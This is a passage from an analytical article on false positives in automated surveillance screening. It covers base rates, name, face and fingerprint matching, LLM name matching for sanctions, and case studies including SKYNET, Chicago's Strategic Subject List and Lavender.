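Their practical evidence is a shorter list from Seisint, the firm where MATRIX began. Its owner, Hank Asher, named the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stressed that more than 99% of the list was wrong, but an agency could investigate 1,200 people, and finding five of the 19 hijackers that way would have been extraordinary. The main problem is that Asher made the list after the attackers and their methods were known.

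Two years later, a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reached a similar conclusion. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee reasoned that unusual behaviour is far more often innocent than threatening, so the false leads would exhaust any reasonable number of investigators. It added that an agency rarely knows for certain who in its data is a terrorist, so it has little to test or improve the software with.

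The base rate of terrorism is lower than most examples assume. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimated that about three new jihadist terrorists emerge per 100 million people in the West each year. At that rate, a country of 10 million would produce one about every three years.

### The reply

Kim Taipale, who ran a research organisation on technology and security, answered Jonas and Harper before a Senate committee a month after their paper came out. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, accepted their arithmetic. In his own example, a system that is 99.9% accurate searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists, finds 2,997 of them and wrongly flags 299,997 other people. He objected that nobody would sensibly run one test on one database and then act on the result.

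He described screening in stages, with cheap tests to narrow the population and more expensive ones for whoever is left. An agency might start with all frequent-flyer accounts, pick out those that several people share, and then check only those for links to a known suspect. A further check that cleared 99 of every 100 wrongly flagged people would cut the 10,000 false positives in the earlier example to about 100, as long as it did not tend to repeat the mistakes of the original screening.

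Screening a narrower population can also help, but only if it is much narrower. Pollanen gives a formula for the largest population an agency can screen at a chosen precision. For half the flags to be right, that population is the number of targets multiplied by the sensitivity and divided by the false positive rate. In the 10-million example, that is 90,000 people, so the agency would have to exclude more than 99% of the population without excluding any of the 100 targets.

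Screening only a broad category of people still leaves almost all flags false. The Intercept (2017) quoted a calculation by Sageman in which police forces across the West apply a profile to 25 million Muslims, of whom 22 become terrorists in a given year. Even if the profile caught all 22 and was wrong about only 1% of the rest, the police would arrest 250,000 innocent people. Restricting the search to Muslims raises the base rate almost thirtyfold compared with the West as a whole, but only about 1 flag in 11,000 is correct. It also makes religion the basis for suspicion, which the European directive on passenger data forbids.

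Strong evidence about particular people works much better. Jonas and Harper described how American officials had connected two of the September 2001 hijackers to al-Qaeda well before the attacks and put them on a State Department watchlist that August. The hijackers had shared addresses, telephone numbers and credit cards, so an investigator who started from those two could have found others.

A larger share of flags is correct when investigators screen only the contacts of a known suspect. Suppose a suspect has 50 close contacts, five of them accomplices. The base rate is then 10%, and the system from the 10-million example would have a precision of 99%. In practice an innocent friend of a terrorist looks more suspicious than a stranger, so the false positive rate would be higher. But even if the system wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent contacts, half its flags would be correct.

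The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Jonas and Harper allowed an exception for data already known to contain many terrorists. Taipale noted that Jonas had earlier written that data mining could be "quite useful" for ranking many existing leads, such as people with expired visas. Taipale wanted agencies to use a match only as a reason to look further. The National Research Council thought that searching for a pattern seen in earlier plots might help analysts decide where to look.

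Supporters and critics still disagree about whether an agency can narrow the population far enough using patterns of behaviour, with no known suspect to start from. Taipale thought a system could learn from lesser activities that come before an attack, such as identity theft, which are common enough to study. This answers the objection that there are too few attacks to learn from, but the system would mostly flag identity thieves who were not planning an attack. He cited research models in which screening in several stages greatly reduced false positives and missed almost no targets, but he accepted that real systems needed more study. The National Research Council found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes then in use. On the published evidence, supporters of such screening had not tested in the field whether it works for rare threats.

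### When not to screen

Low precision alone does not show that screening is unjustified, because that also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Precision can also be high. If 5,000 of the 10 million people had outstanding warrants, and a system flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else, 82% of its flags would be correct.

These numbers are enough to rule out screening if the agency cannot examine the flags it expects. At an hour each, checking 10,090 flags would occupy about six people for a year. At a week each, it would occupy more than 200, who would then be unavailable for investigations that began with real evidence. An agency without enough staff will probably skip the checks or do them badly, and so act on flags even though 99% of them are false.

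Screening is also a bad idea when no later check can tell a target from anyone else. The reply to Jonas and Harper depends on such a check. There may be none for a prediction that someone may turn violent. A second officer who reads the same file will tend to accept the computer's flag.

For the rarest threats, the screened population may contain almost no one to find. At Sageman's base rate, screening 10 million people once a year with the system in the example would wrongly flag about 33,000 people for every new terrorist in the population. Many of the same harmless travellers would be flagged each year.

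Pollanen's 2026 paper gives a quick test for any proposal. The sensitivity divided by the false positive rate is how many times likelier the system is to flag a target than a non-target. For at least half the flags to be right, this ratio must be at least the number of non-targets per target. If 3% of defendants would commit a violent offence, the ratio has to be about 32. Pollanen estimates that existing court tools manage between 2 and 6, which makes their precision roughly 6 to 16%. If one person in 100,000 is a target, the ratio has to be 99,999. The system in the example is far better than the court tools, but its ratio is only 900. Adjusting the scores afterwards to match observed frequencies does not help, because it leaves people in the same order.

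Although these calculations are old and simple, *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) concludes that the EU's courts and lawmakers struggle to account for the base rate fallacy. It suggests interpreting the EU's AI Act as requiring the companies that make such systems to warn agencies about the number of false positives. Participants in the paper's experiment found false positives in travel screening surprisingly acceptable, so public complaints may not alert agencies to the problem if the companies don't.

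An agency that does not know its system's false positive rate should estimate it before screening begins. Because almost everyone is a non-target, the agency can get a good estimate by running the system on a random sample of ordinary records and measuring the share it flags. This still intrudes on the people in the sample. For that reason, the National Research Council recommended using artificial data for research, while accepting that artificial data cannot fully prove that a method works.

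Whatever data a test uses, it needs enough records to estimate the false positive rate. The TSA had 32 simulated records for testing CAPPS II, its abandoned passenger-screening system. Even if the system had flagged none of them wrongly, the true false positive rate could have been as high as 9%. To be reasonably sure of a rate below 0.1%, the agency would have needed about 3,000 records of harmless passengers with no false flags.

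## Matching records to the right person

Some false positives come from mistaken identity, and an agency can reduce these without knowing who is dangerous. It has to decide whether two records, such as an airline booking and a watchlist entry, describe the same person. The records rarely share an identity number, so software has to compare names, birth dates, faces or fingerprints, all of which can be similar in two different people.

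### Comparing names

Banks compare names on a huge scale because sanctions laws forbid them to deal with people and companies on government lists. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the US Federal Reserve describe the usual method.

The software first normalises the names, rewriting them in one standard form. It puts everything in lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and expands abbreviations, so that "Ltd" becomes "limited". Expanding abbreviations can introduce errors, because "St." may stand for "street" or "saint".

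Each pair of names gets a similarity score, often from 0 to 100. One common score starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. Dividing that number by the length of the longer name gives the share that differs, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the score. Another score, Jaro-Winkler, counts the letters that two names have in common and gives extra weight to a shared beginning. The US Treasury's sanctions search uses both, along with a method that compares how names sound. Pairs that score at or above the agency's threshold become possible matches.

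Transliteration, the rewriting of a name in another script, makes matching much harder. Names on the Treasury's lists most often come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, and a name from any of these languages can have several correct English spellings.

Suppose the police have a warrant for a man named Fedor Kovalev. Both his names contain the Russian letter ё, which can appear in English documents as "e" or "yo". He makes two bookings under different spellings, and four other people with similar names also travel.

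| Name on the booking | Traveller | Letters changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedor Kovalev | A namesake | 0 | 100 |
| Fyodor Kovalev | The wanted man | 2 | 86 |
| Egor Kovalev | Someone else | 2 | 85 |
| Fedor Kovalenko | Someone else | 3 | 80 |
| Igor Kovalev | Someone else | 3 | 77 |
| Fyodor Kovalyov | The wanted man | 4 | 73 |

At a threshold of 90, the system misses both of Kovalev's bookings and flags only his namesake. At 80, it catches one booking and flags three other people. At 70, it catches both and flags all four of the others. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but flags more of the wrong people, and no threshold in this example separates Kovalev from everyone else.

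A better rule for normalising names would help more than a better threshold. If the software rewrote "yo" as "e" before comparing names, both of Kovalev's bookings would score 100, and a threshold of 90 would catch them and wrongly flag only his namesake. But the rule suits only Russian names. If the software applied it to everyone, it would turn the Korean name Myong into the Chinese name Meng.

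### Birth dates and linked databases

Only information beyond the name can distinguish Kovalev from a man with exactly the same name. Suppose 100 other people in the country share his name and their birth dates fall evenly over 60 years. The chance that at least one of them has his exact date of birth is about 0.5%. If the warrant gives only a year of birth, one or two of them will match it.

Dates contain errors too. "03/04/1970" means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York, and some offices enter 1 January when nobody knows the day. A system that requires an exact date can miss a target because of one such error, but accepting inexact dates also matches some of the namesakes that an exact date would rule out.

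Agencies often want to link several databases to put a person's bookings, visas and criminal history in one file. The standard way to decide whether two records belong together, the Fellegi–Sunter model, gives each field a weight. The weight is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to one person, divided by the chance that it agrees if they belong to two. Strangers have the same sex about half the time, so agreement on sex has a weight of only about 2. About one pair of strangers in 22,000 shares a full birth date. If clerical errors are rare enough that one person's records agree on the date 95% of the time, agreement on it has a weight of about 21,000. The software multiplies the weights and links the records if the product is large enough.

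Multiplying assumes that the fields are independent, which often isn't true. Twins who live together share a surname, an address and a birth date, so three strong weights can cause their records to be matched as one person's.

A wrong link can do more damage than a single wrong flag because it stays in the file. If a system makes four links for each person and each link is right 99% of the time, about 4% of files will contain somebody else's data, or about 390,000 people in a population of 10 million. The extra data also makes a chance match with a suspicious pattern more likely.

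### Language models as name matchers

Allen and Hatfield tested whether large language models compare names better than the older methods. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and paired each with four others. One was identical, one was plainly different, one was the same name or address written differently, and one was a near miss, such as "Haven Banking Co." for "Havin Bank Limited". Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the close variants, and the researchers checked them. Eight models from four companies then scored the 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

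Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models found as many true matches and produced 80% fewer false positives. Conventional software gave similar scores to true matches and to near misses such as Kovalev and Kovalenko. The language models mostly scored pairs close to 0 or 100, so changing the threshold made little difference.

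If that result carried over to screening people, the 92% cut would leave 800 false positives instead of 10,000 in the earlier example of 10 million people, and precision would rise from 0.9% to about 10%. But we can't tell from the study whether it would. Allen and Hatfield left out the names of individuals because the lists contain so many phonetic transliterations of them, and the ten countries they covered all use the Latin alphabet. They compared pairs rather than searching a whole list, where each traveller has many more chances to resemble somebody. Half of their pairs were true matches, while in real screening almost none are. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher on the same test, but that wouldn't show whether the method works on personal names.

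The larger language models were also slow, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons, while conventional software took seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade, in which conventional software decided the easy pairs and passed only the doubtful ones to a language model. It took 45% less time than the language model alone and was just as accurate.

A language model's ability to read more than the name may be its most useful feature for matching people. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) compares the task to asking friends "Which Stephen?", when they would mention his school or an old girlfriend, not his tax number. OpenSanctions, which supplies sanctions data, has been experimenting with models that use such background to work out which records describe the same person. The approach needs a watchlist with some biographical detail, because an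 entry with only a name and a year gives the model little information to compare.

### Matching faces

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the facial features. It gives each pair of templates a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold, as with name matching. In live recognition, a camera scans people in a public place and the software compares each face with every image on a watchlist.

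The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested one such product in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The test used video from 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, mostly about ten times each. The laboratory searched for them in a list of 180,000 images and then calculated the results for shorter lists. The results below are for a list of 18,000.

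| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Unlisted people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83% | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

The number of false matches grows with the number of faces scanned and the length of the list, because every extra face or image is another chance for two strangers to look alike. As long as errors are rare, a list ten times as long produces ten times as many false matches. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory expects the software to flag 1 in 57,000 unlisted people with a list of 1,800 images, and 1 in 5,700 with a list of 18,000. The share of listed people the software recognises hardly changes, so the same software is less accurate with a longer list.

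These figures are less exact than they look. At a threshold of 55, there were seven false alerts in almost 4,000 laboratory walks, all caused by just three volunteers. A slightly different group of volunteers could have produced a very different rate.

### The Western Australian trial

Police in Western Australia ran live face recognition for about four months in 2026. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results of 100 deployments at 43 locations, which ended on 31 October. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. Police arrested 122 people, spoke to 146 registered sex offenders and checked on the welfare of ten people. Officers approached all nine people wrongly flagged but arrested none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises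 a Guardian report.

The police calculated an error rate of 0.00065% by dividing the nine errors by all the faces scanned. This is close to the false positive rate. Nine of the 292 alerts were wrong, or about 3%, so precision was about 97%. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes the police calculation.

Either way, the result is far better than those of most systems discussed so far. The list was short. The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial* reports that it had more than 4,000 people on it. If each had one photograph on the list, the software made roughly 5.5 billion comparisons, and about one in 600 million was a false match. At that rate, a list of 40,000 would have produced about 90 false alerts.

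The base rate also helped keep the share of false alerts low. About one scan in 4,900 led to a correct alert, because the police were looking for thousands of people who live in the state and go about in public. If only three listed people had walked past the cameras, the same nine errors would have made up at least three-quarters of the alerts. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a similar case, in which rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces for £320,000. The scans produced one false match and led directly to no arrests.

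Neither trial measured sensitivity, because nobody knows how many people on the lists walked past unrecognised. A test like the National Physical Laboratory's can measure sensitivity because the volunteers are on the list and the researchers know when each one walked past.

### Searching a large database for an unknown person

Police also use face recognition after a crime to identify someone in a photograph. Britain's Police National Database holds about 19 million images taken in custody, and officers search it about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

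Facial recognition software is very good at finding a person who is in the database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the version of Cognitec's software that the police were using. In 3,513 searches of about 180,000 images, the correct person was the top match 3,510 times. The photographs were mostly of good quality, though, and images from shop cameras often are not.

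When the right person is not in the database, every candidate the software returns is wrong, and only the threshold can stop it from returning one. In the test, a third of such searches returned at least one candidate at a threshold of 0.7, compared with 2.7% at 0.8 and none at 0.9. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so it contains far more people who might resemble someone who is not in it.

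Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was arrested because the FBI wrongly matched him to a fingerprint from the Madrid commuter train bombings. The bombs killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004, and Spanish police found the print on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched databases holding millions of prints, and the computer returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner decided that one of them, Mayfield, had left the print, and a second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

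The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) recounts what followed. The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and found nothing specifically linking him to the attack. Spanish police told the FBI on 13 April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its result and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness. On 19 May a court-appointed fingerprint expert also matched the print to Mayfield. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day, and the FBI later apologised.

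Daoud's prints were not in the database that the FBI searched, so the computer, as designed, returned the most similar prints it had. One of them, Mayfield's, was extraordinarily similar. Ten of the features that the examiners used to identify Mayfield also appeared in Daoud's print. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the size of the database and the power of the search made it more likely that the FBI would find a confusingly similar print from the wrong person. It found no systematic study of how rare such a resemblance is, so nobody could say how much weight the similarity deserved, as scientists can for DNA.

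The examiners made the error worse by working backwards from Mayfield's print. After finding ten similar features, they began to see others in the blurred Madrid print that were really in Mayfield's. They also explained away differences, for example by deciding that the upper left part of the Madrid print came from a separate touch. Mayfield is a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. The examiners did not know this when they first identified him, but the inspector general thought it probably contributed to their later reluctance to re-examine the match.

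### Differences between groups

Face recognition produces more wrong matches for some groups than for others. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software shows how large the gap can be and how it changes with the threshold.

| Group | Wrong candidate returned, threshold 0.8 | Right person found, threshold 0.8 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
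| Asian | 4.0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, the software found the right person about equally often in every group, but it returned by far the most wrong candidates for Black women. At 0.9, it returned no wrong candidates for anyone, but it missed more people, and missed Black men most often.

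A search like this puts at risk people in the police database who resemble the person in the photograph, usually people of the same sex and ethnic group. The laboratory estimated who the wrong candidates would be if the search photographs reflected the people police arrest. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests but made up 9% of the top wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.7. The real share will be different because the test database held equal numbers from each group.

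In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that false positive rates in face recognition often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches occur mainly because two faces really are similar, and they occur even in excellent photographs, so poor photographs do not explain the gap. Bad lighting and camera angles mostly cause the opposite error, when the software fails to recognise a person in two photographs. An algorithm trained on too few faces from one group may give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from that group. A single threshold for everyone then flags more of them, and searching a long list multiplies the difference.

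A test may also be too small to detect a difference in error rates between groups. The Corsight software passed the National Physical Laboratory's fairness test at a threshold of 55 because the differences were not statistically significant, but there were only seven false alerts, probably too few to show a significant difference. At 50, where there were more errors, the difference was significant. With a list of 18,000, the software would wrongly flag about 1 Black woman in 375, worse than the 1 in 1,000 that British police guidance allows. With a list of 1,800, it would wrongly flag about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory judged it fair. The nine false alerts in Western Australia are too few to show whether one group was wrongly flagged at a higher rate. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier test of software from NEC, which supplied the Australian trial, found more false positives for Black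 people at lower thresholds.

British police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of the national database to reduce the bias. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not say which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says the software finds the right person more than 99% of the time at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

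Newer software should narrow the gap. The police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was already out, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that the later versions had much less bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement, which it says the police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 police inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

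### Errors in the list itself

Perfect matching would end wrong-person errors, but it would not correct a list that contains the wrong people. In the nine incorrect alerts in Western Australia, the camera system matched a person to someone else's entry. If police had withdrawn somebody's warrant and forgotten to delete the entry, an alert for that person would still count as correct. If 5% of the 283 correct alerts involved an entry like that, there would be about 14 of them, more than the nine errors police reported.

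Bot Mutiny reports that the same inspectors found British forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. To find out how many of its flags are wrong, an agency therefore has to check that each flag is for the right person and also check a sample of its list entries against the original evidence.

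## Scoring people by patterns and statistical models

To look for people who aren't on any watchlist, an agency can work out what its known targets have in common and search everyone's records for people who resemble them. A statistical model does this by scoring each person.

### How a model learns from known cases

The model learns from the records of known cases, whom the agency believes to be targets, and of a much larger group of ordinary people. Software turns each person's records into features, such as the number of journeys or arrests in a year, and looks for the combination of features that best separates the known cases from everyone else. In a simple model, each feature has a weight, and a person's score is the weighted total. A random forest, a common alternative, builds hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, and a person's score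 is the share of trees that classify them as a target.

An agency seldom has a list of people it knows to be harmless, so it usually takes a random sample of the population and assumes it contains no targets. This is nearly true when targets are rare.

A high score therefore means that someone resembles the known cases in the features the software picked out, and when there are few cases, it will pick out some features by accident. Suppose an agency has seven known targets and 80 yes-or-no features, each true of half the population. The chance that all seven agree on any one feature by luck is 1 in 64 (2 × ½⁷), so across 80 features the agency should expect one or two coincidences. The software can't separate a coincidence from a real habit of the group, so it uses both and flags strangers who share the coincidence, an error called overfitting. With 100 known targets, the chance that all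 of them would agree on any one feature by luck is almost zero.

Overfitting is easy to miss because an overfitted model does very well on the cases it learned from. Developers therefore hold some cases back, train the model without them and check whether it finds them. With seven cases, they can hold back one at a time and train on the other six. The method is sound, but seven results are too few for a precise estimate. If the model finds four of the seven, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Like any test on known offenders, this one also can't show how well the model would find targets who are unlike them.

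### SKYNET

In a programme called SKYNET, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to learn from seven cases how to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistani mobile phone records. Its analysts described the results in secret slides dated June 2012. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, which appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015).

The records were metadata, such as which mast a phone connected to and when, and did not include the content of calls. The analysts scored about 55 million phones, all those they had seen in Pakistan but not outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They searched this large part of the country's population by behaviour alone and chose not to trace calls from known suspects, although starting with a suspect's contacts gives the highest base rate.

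The test compared seven phones that belonged to known couriers with 100,000 random phones, whose owners were assumed to be harmless, and held back one courier's phone at a time. The threshold was set so that the model found half the couriers, and the test recorded how many ordinary phones it flagged at that setting. The table applies the resulting false positive rates to all 55 million phones. Its last column assumes that couriers used 1,000 of those phones, which is an invented figure.

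| Method | False positive rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | 0.005% |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| Random forest with extra training cases | 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the same figure of about 99,000 wrongly flagged phones for the 0.18% rate. Cutting the false-positive rate from 20% to 0.008% was a large improvement, but by Bayes' rule the best version would still have flagged nine harmless people for every courier it found, and it missed half of the couriers. If couriers used only 100 phones, 99 of every 100 flags would have been wrong.

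The real false positive rates were probably higher than the slides suggest. A rate of 0.008% in a sample of 100,000 is eight phones. The slides describe holding back the couriers' phones but don't mention holding back any of the ordinary ones. If the analysts tested the model on the same ordinary phones used to train it, the random forest would have nearly memorised them as harmless, and the test would have produced too few false positives. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights data, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the agency trained the model, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Jim Treinen, a security researcher who spoke to SC Magazine, also thought that so few training cases risked overly optimistic results.

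The analysts found the extra training cases by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones that had "interesting" travel patterns. This was a problem because the model was meant to find people who travelled like couriers, so the analysts had partly taught it their own idea of how couriers travel. The results table in the ACLU's copy of the slides shows that the extra cases cut false positives twentyfold but slightly worsened a separate measure of how near the top the known couriers ranked.

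The analysts also ran the model on all 55 million phones and looked at the 500 with the highest scores. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of these phones, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The model was clearly better than chance at finding phones that interested the NSA. But an agency can monitor a phone for many reasons, and the result doesn't show who owned the other 479.

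One slide does name a phone's owner, Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His was probably the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. A journalist who reports on militants has to travel to meet them, so his phone will move much as a courier's does. If Zaidan was only doing his job, flagging him was a wrong-judgement error, and more phone data might only have raised his score. He already had an entry in the database that feeds the US terrorist watchlist, so an analyst could easily have taken the score and the entry as confirming each other.

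Nobody has documented a link between a SKYNET score and a drone strike, although Privacy International's headline suggested that SKYNET may have killed thousands. US drone strikes in Pakistan had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people by then. The slides cover a preliminary experiment and don't mention strikes, and Popular Science pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether the NSA later refined the method or dropped it. SC Magazine concluded that the algorithm was "probably not" killing thousands of innocent people. A 0.18% false positive rate would have flagged at least 25 times as many harmless phones as there were people killed, which is also evidence against a direct link. A score could still have led an analyst to investigate someone who later became the target of a strike, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

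### When arrests train the model

Police forces have far more cases to learn from than the NSA had, so overfitting is a smaller risk for them. But most of their cases are arrests, which depend on where officers were looking as well as on what the suspect did, so a model trained on them can end up predicting police behaviour.

Suppose two hypothetical districts each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit a crime every year, and the police have enough patrols to catch 30 offenders. They have always sent two-thirds of the patrols to the first district, so they arrest 20 people there and 10 in the second. A model trained on those arrests will rate residents of the first district as twice as dangerous. If the police then allocate patrols in proportion to the scores, they will again make 20 and 10 arrests, and the forecast will appear correct. If they instead favour the high-scoring district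 more heavily and send it five-sixths of the patrols, they will make 25 arrests there and five in the second. A model trained on the new arrests will rate residents of the first district as five times as dangerous, although both districts still have the same number of offenders.

Testing the model against new arrests would not reveal the problem. A better test would use something that depends less on where police patrol, such as the number of people shot.

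### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police began scoring people in 2012 to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for the work. The police began using the first version in March 2013, with a list of 426 people they called "persons of interest". Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated that pilot for RAND, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice*.

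The first version estimated a person's risk of being murdered from only two inputs. The first was the number of people they had been arrested with who were later murdered. The second was the number of later murder victims one step further away, who had been arrested with someone the person had been arrested with. Recent arrests counted for more. For people with many such links, the estimate was thousands of times the general public's risk, which the developers did not trust, so they capped the score at 500. The police planned to list everyone at the cap and the 20 highest scorers in each of 22 districts, but staff reviewed the names and changed some.

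RAND tested whether listing people made any difference. The best test would have been to list high scorers at random, but the police refused. However, quotas and changes made by staff had left some people off the list who scored as high as others on it, which let the researchers build a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim, and gave the most weight to those most like the listed people in age, criminal record and score. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273 people. The researchers then compared it with the listed group over the following year.

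Listed people were no less likely to be shot or murdered than people in the comparison group. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this rests on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the comparison group, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. Murders in the city fell after the list came out, but the fall had begun before the list existed. When the researchers ran the analysis as if the list had started in October 2012, they found an equally large drop.

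The police had given their district commanders almost no instructions about what to do with the names. In most districts, officers simply made contact with listed people more often, and two-thirds of the commanders' presentations that RAND observed never mentioned the list. The list was meant to identify possible victims, but the police explained the extra arrests by saying that officers looked at people on it as possible suspects after a shooting. This may have helped them catch people who had shot someone, but it may also have drawn suspicion to people who hadn't. Saunders and colleagues had too few cases to tell. Later versions of the model used arrests for violence as an input, so police who acted on a person's score by arresting them for violence could raise that score.

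The pilot list was poor at predicting who would be murdered. Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the year after it came out, three were on it, a sensitivity of 0.7%. Three of the 426 people on the list were murdered, so its precision was also 0.7%. Listed people were still more than 200 times as likely to be murdered as Chicagoans with no criminal record, so the list was much better than guessing even though it was wrong about almost everyone on it.

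The developers later reported much better results, with 29% of the top 400 people on a newer list becoming involved in gun violence within 18 months. That figure is hard to interpret if it includes arrests, because police who use the list to look for suspects can make its predictions come true. Nobody checked the figure independently. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the police announced that they were already using the fifth.

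By then the model scored everyone whom Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not the arrest involved violence. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The inspector general criticised several features of the design:

- Arrests counted towards the score even if the prosecutors dropped the charges or the court acquitted the person.
- Being shot counted towards the score too, but a shooting victim whom the police had never arrested got no score at all, because only arrested people had an identification number.
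- The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who had stayed out of trouble for years kept their old ones.

The users also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of scored people were confirmed gang members, but one district commander guessed about 95%, and an intelligence officer thought everyone with a score was in a gang. The police put scores in arrest reports, shared them with the sheriff and sometimes sent them to prosecutors. People the police had formally warned because of a score could face harsher charges if they were arrested later.

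There is some evidence that the list also led to weaker arrests. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis at Duke University, compared people who qualified for the pilot list with similar people just outside it. Those who qualified were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges, an effect that came mainly from people with earlier drug arrests. One explanation is that police arrested listed people on thinner evidence. A single thesis can't establish that, but if it is true, the later versions, which counted arrests without convictions, were based partly on police mistakes.

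The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they planned to shut the model down. The grant ran out at the end of September, and they stopped using the model on 1 November, never announcing that it had failed. They had no plan to run it without federal money and had never obtained the software from the institute. The inspector general published the criticisms in January 2020. The report called the scores unreliable, meaning that the data were too old and too poor to act on. It did not measure how well the scores predicted shootings.

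### Lavender

The most serious reported use of scoring is Israel's in Gaza, after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. The army disputes this account.

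Human Rights Watch (2024) found a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". It believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled targets and a large unlabelled population. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist and co-author of a June 2026 paper on Lavender, explained in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that the model scores everyone else from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble the known militants. Officers then choose the threshold above which a person becomes a target.

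If 10% of the 37,000 flags were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Gaza has roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so the false positive rate would be about 0.17%, almost the same as the 0.18% in the SKYNET slides. But Lavender's precision would be 90%, while SKYNET's was probably below 1%. The difference comes from the base rate, because Gaza has tens of thousands of militants in a small population, whereas al-Qaeda's couriers were a tiny group among 55 million phones.

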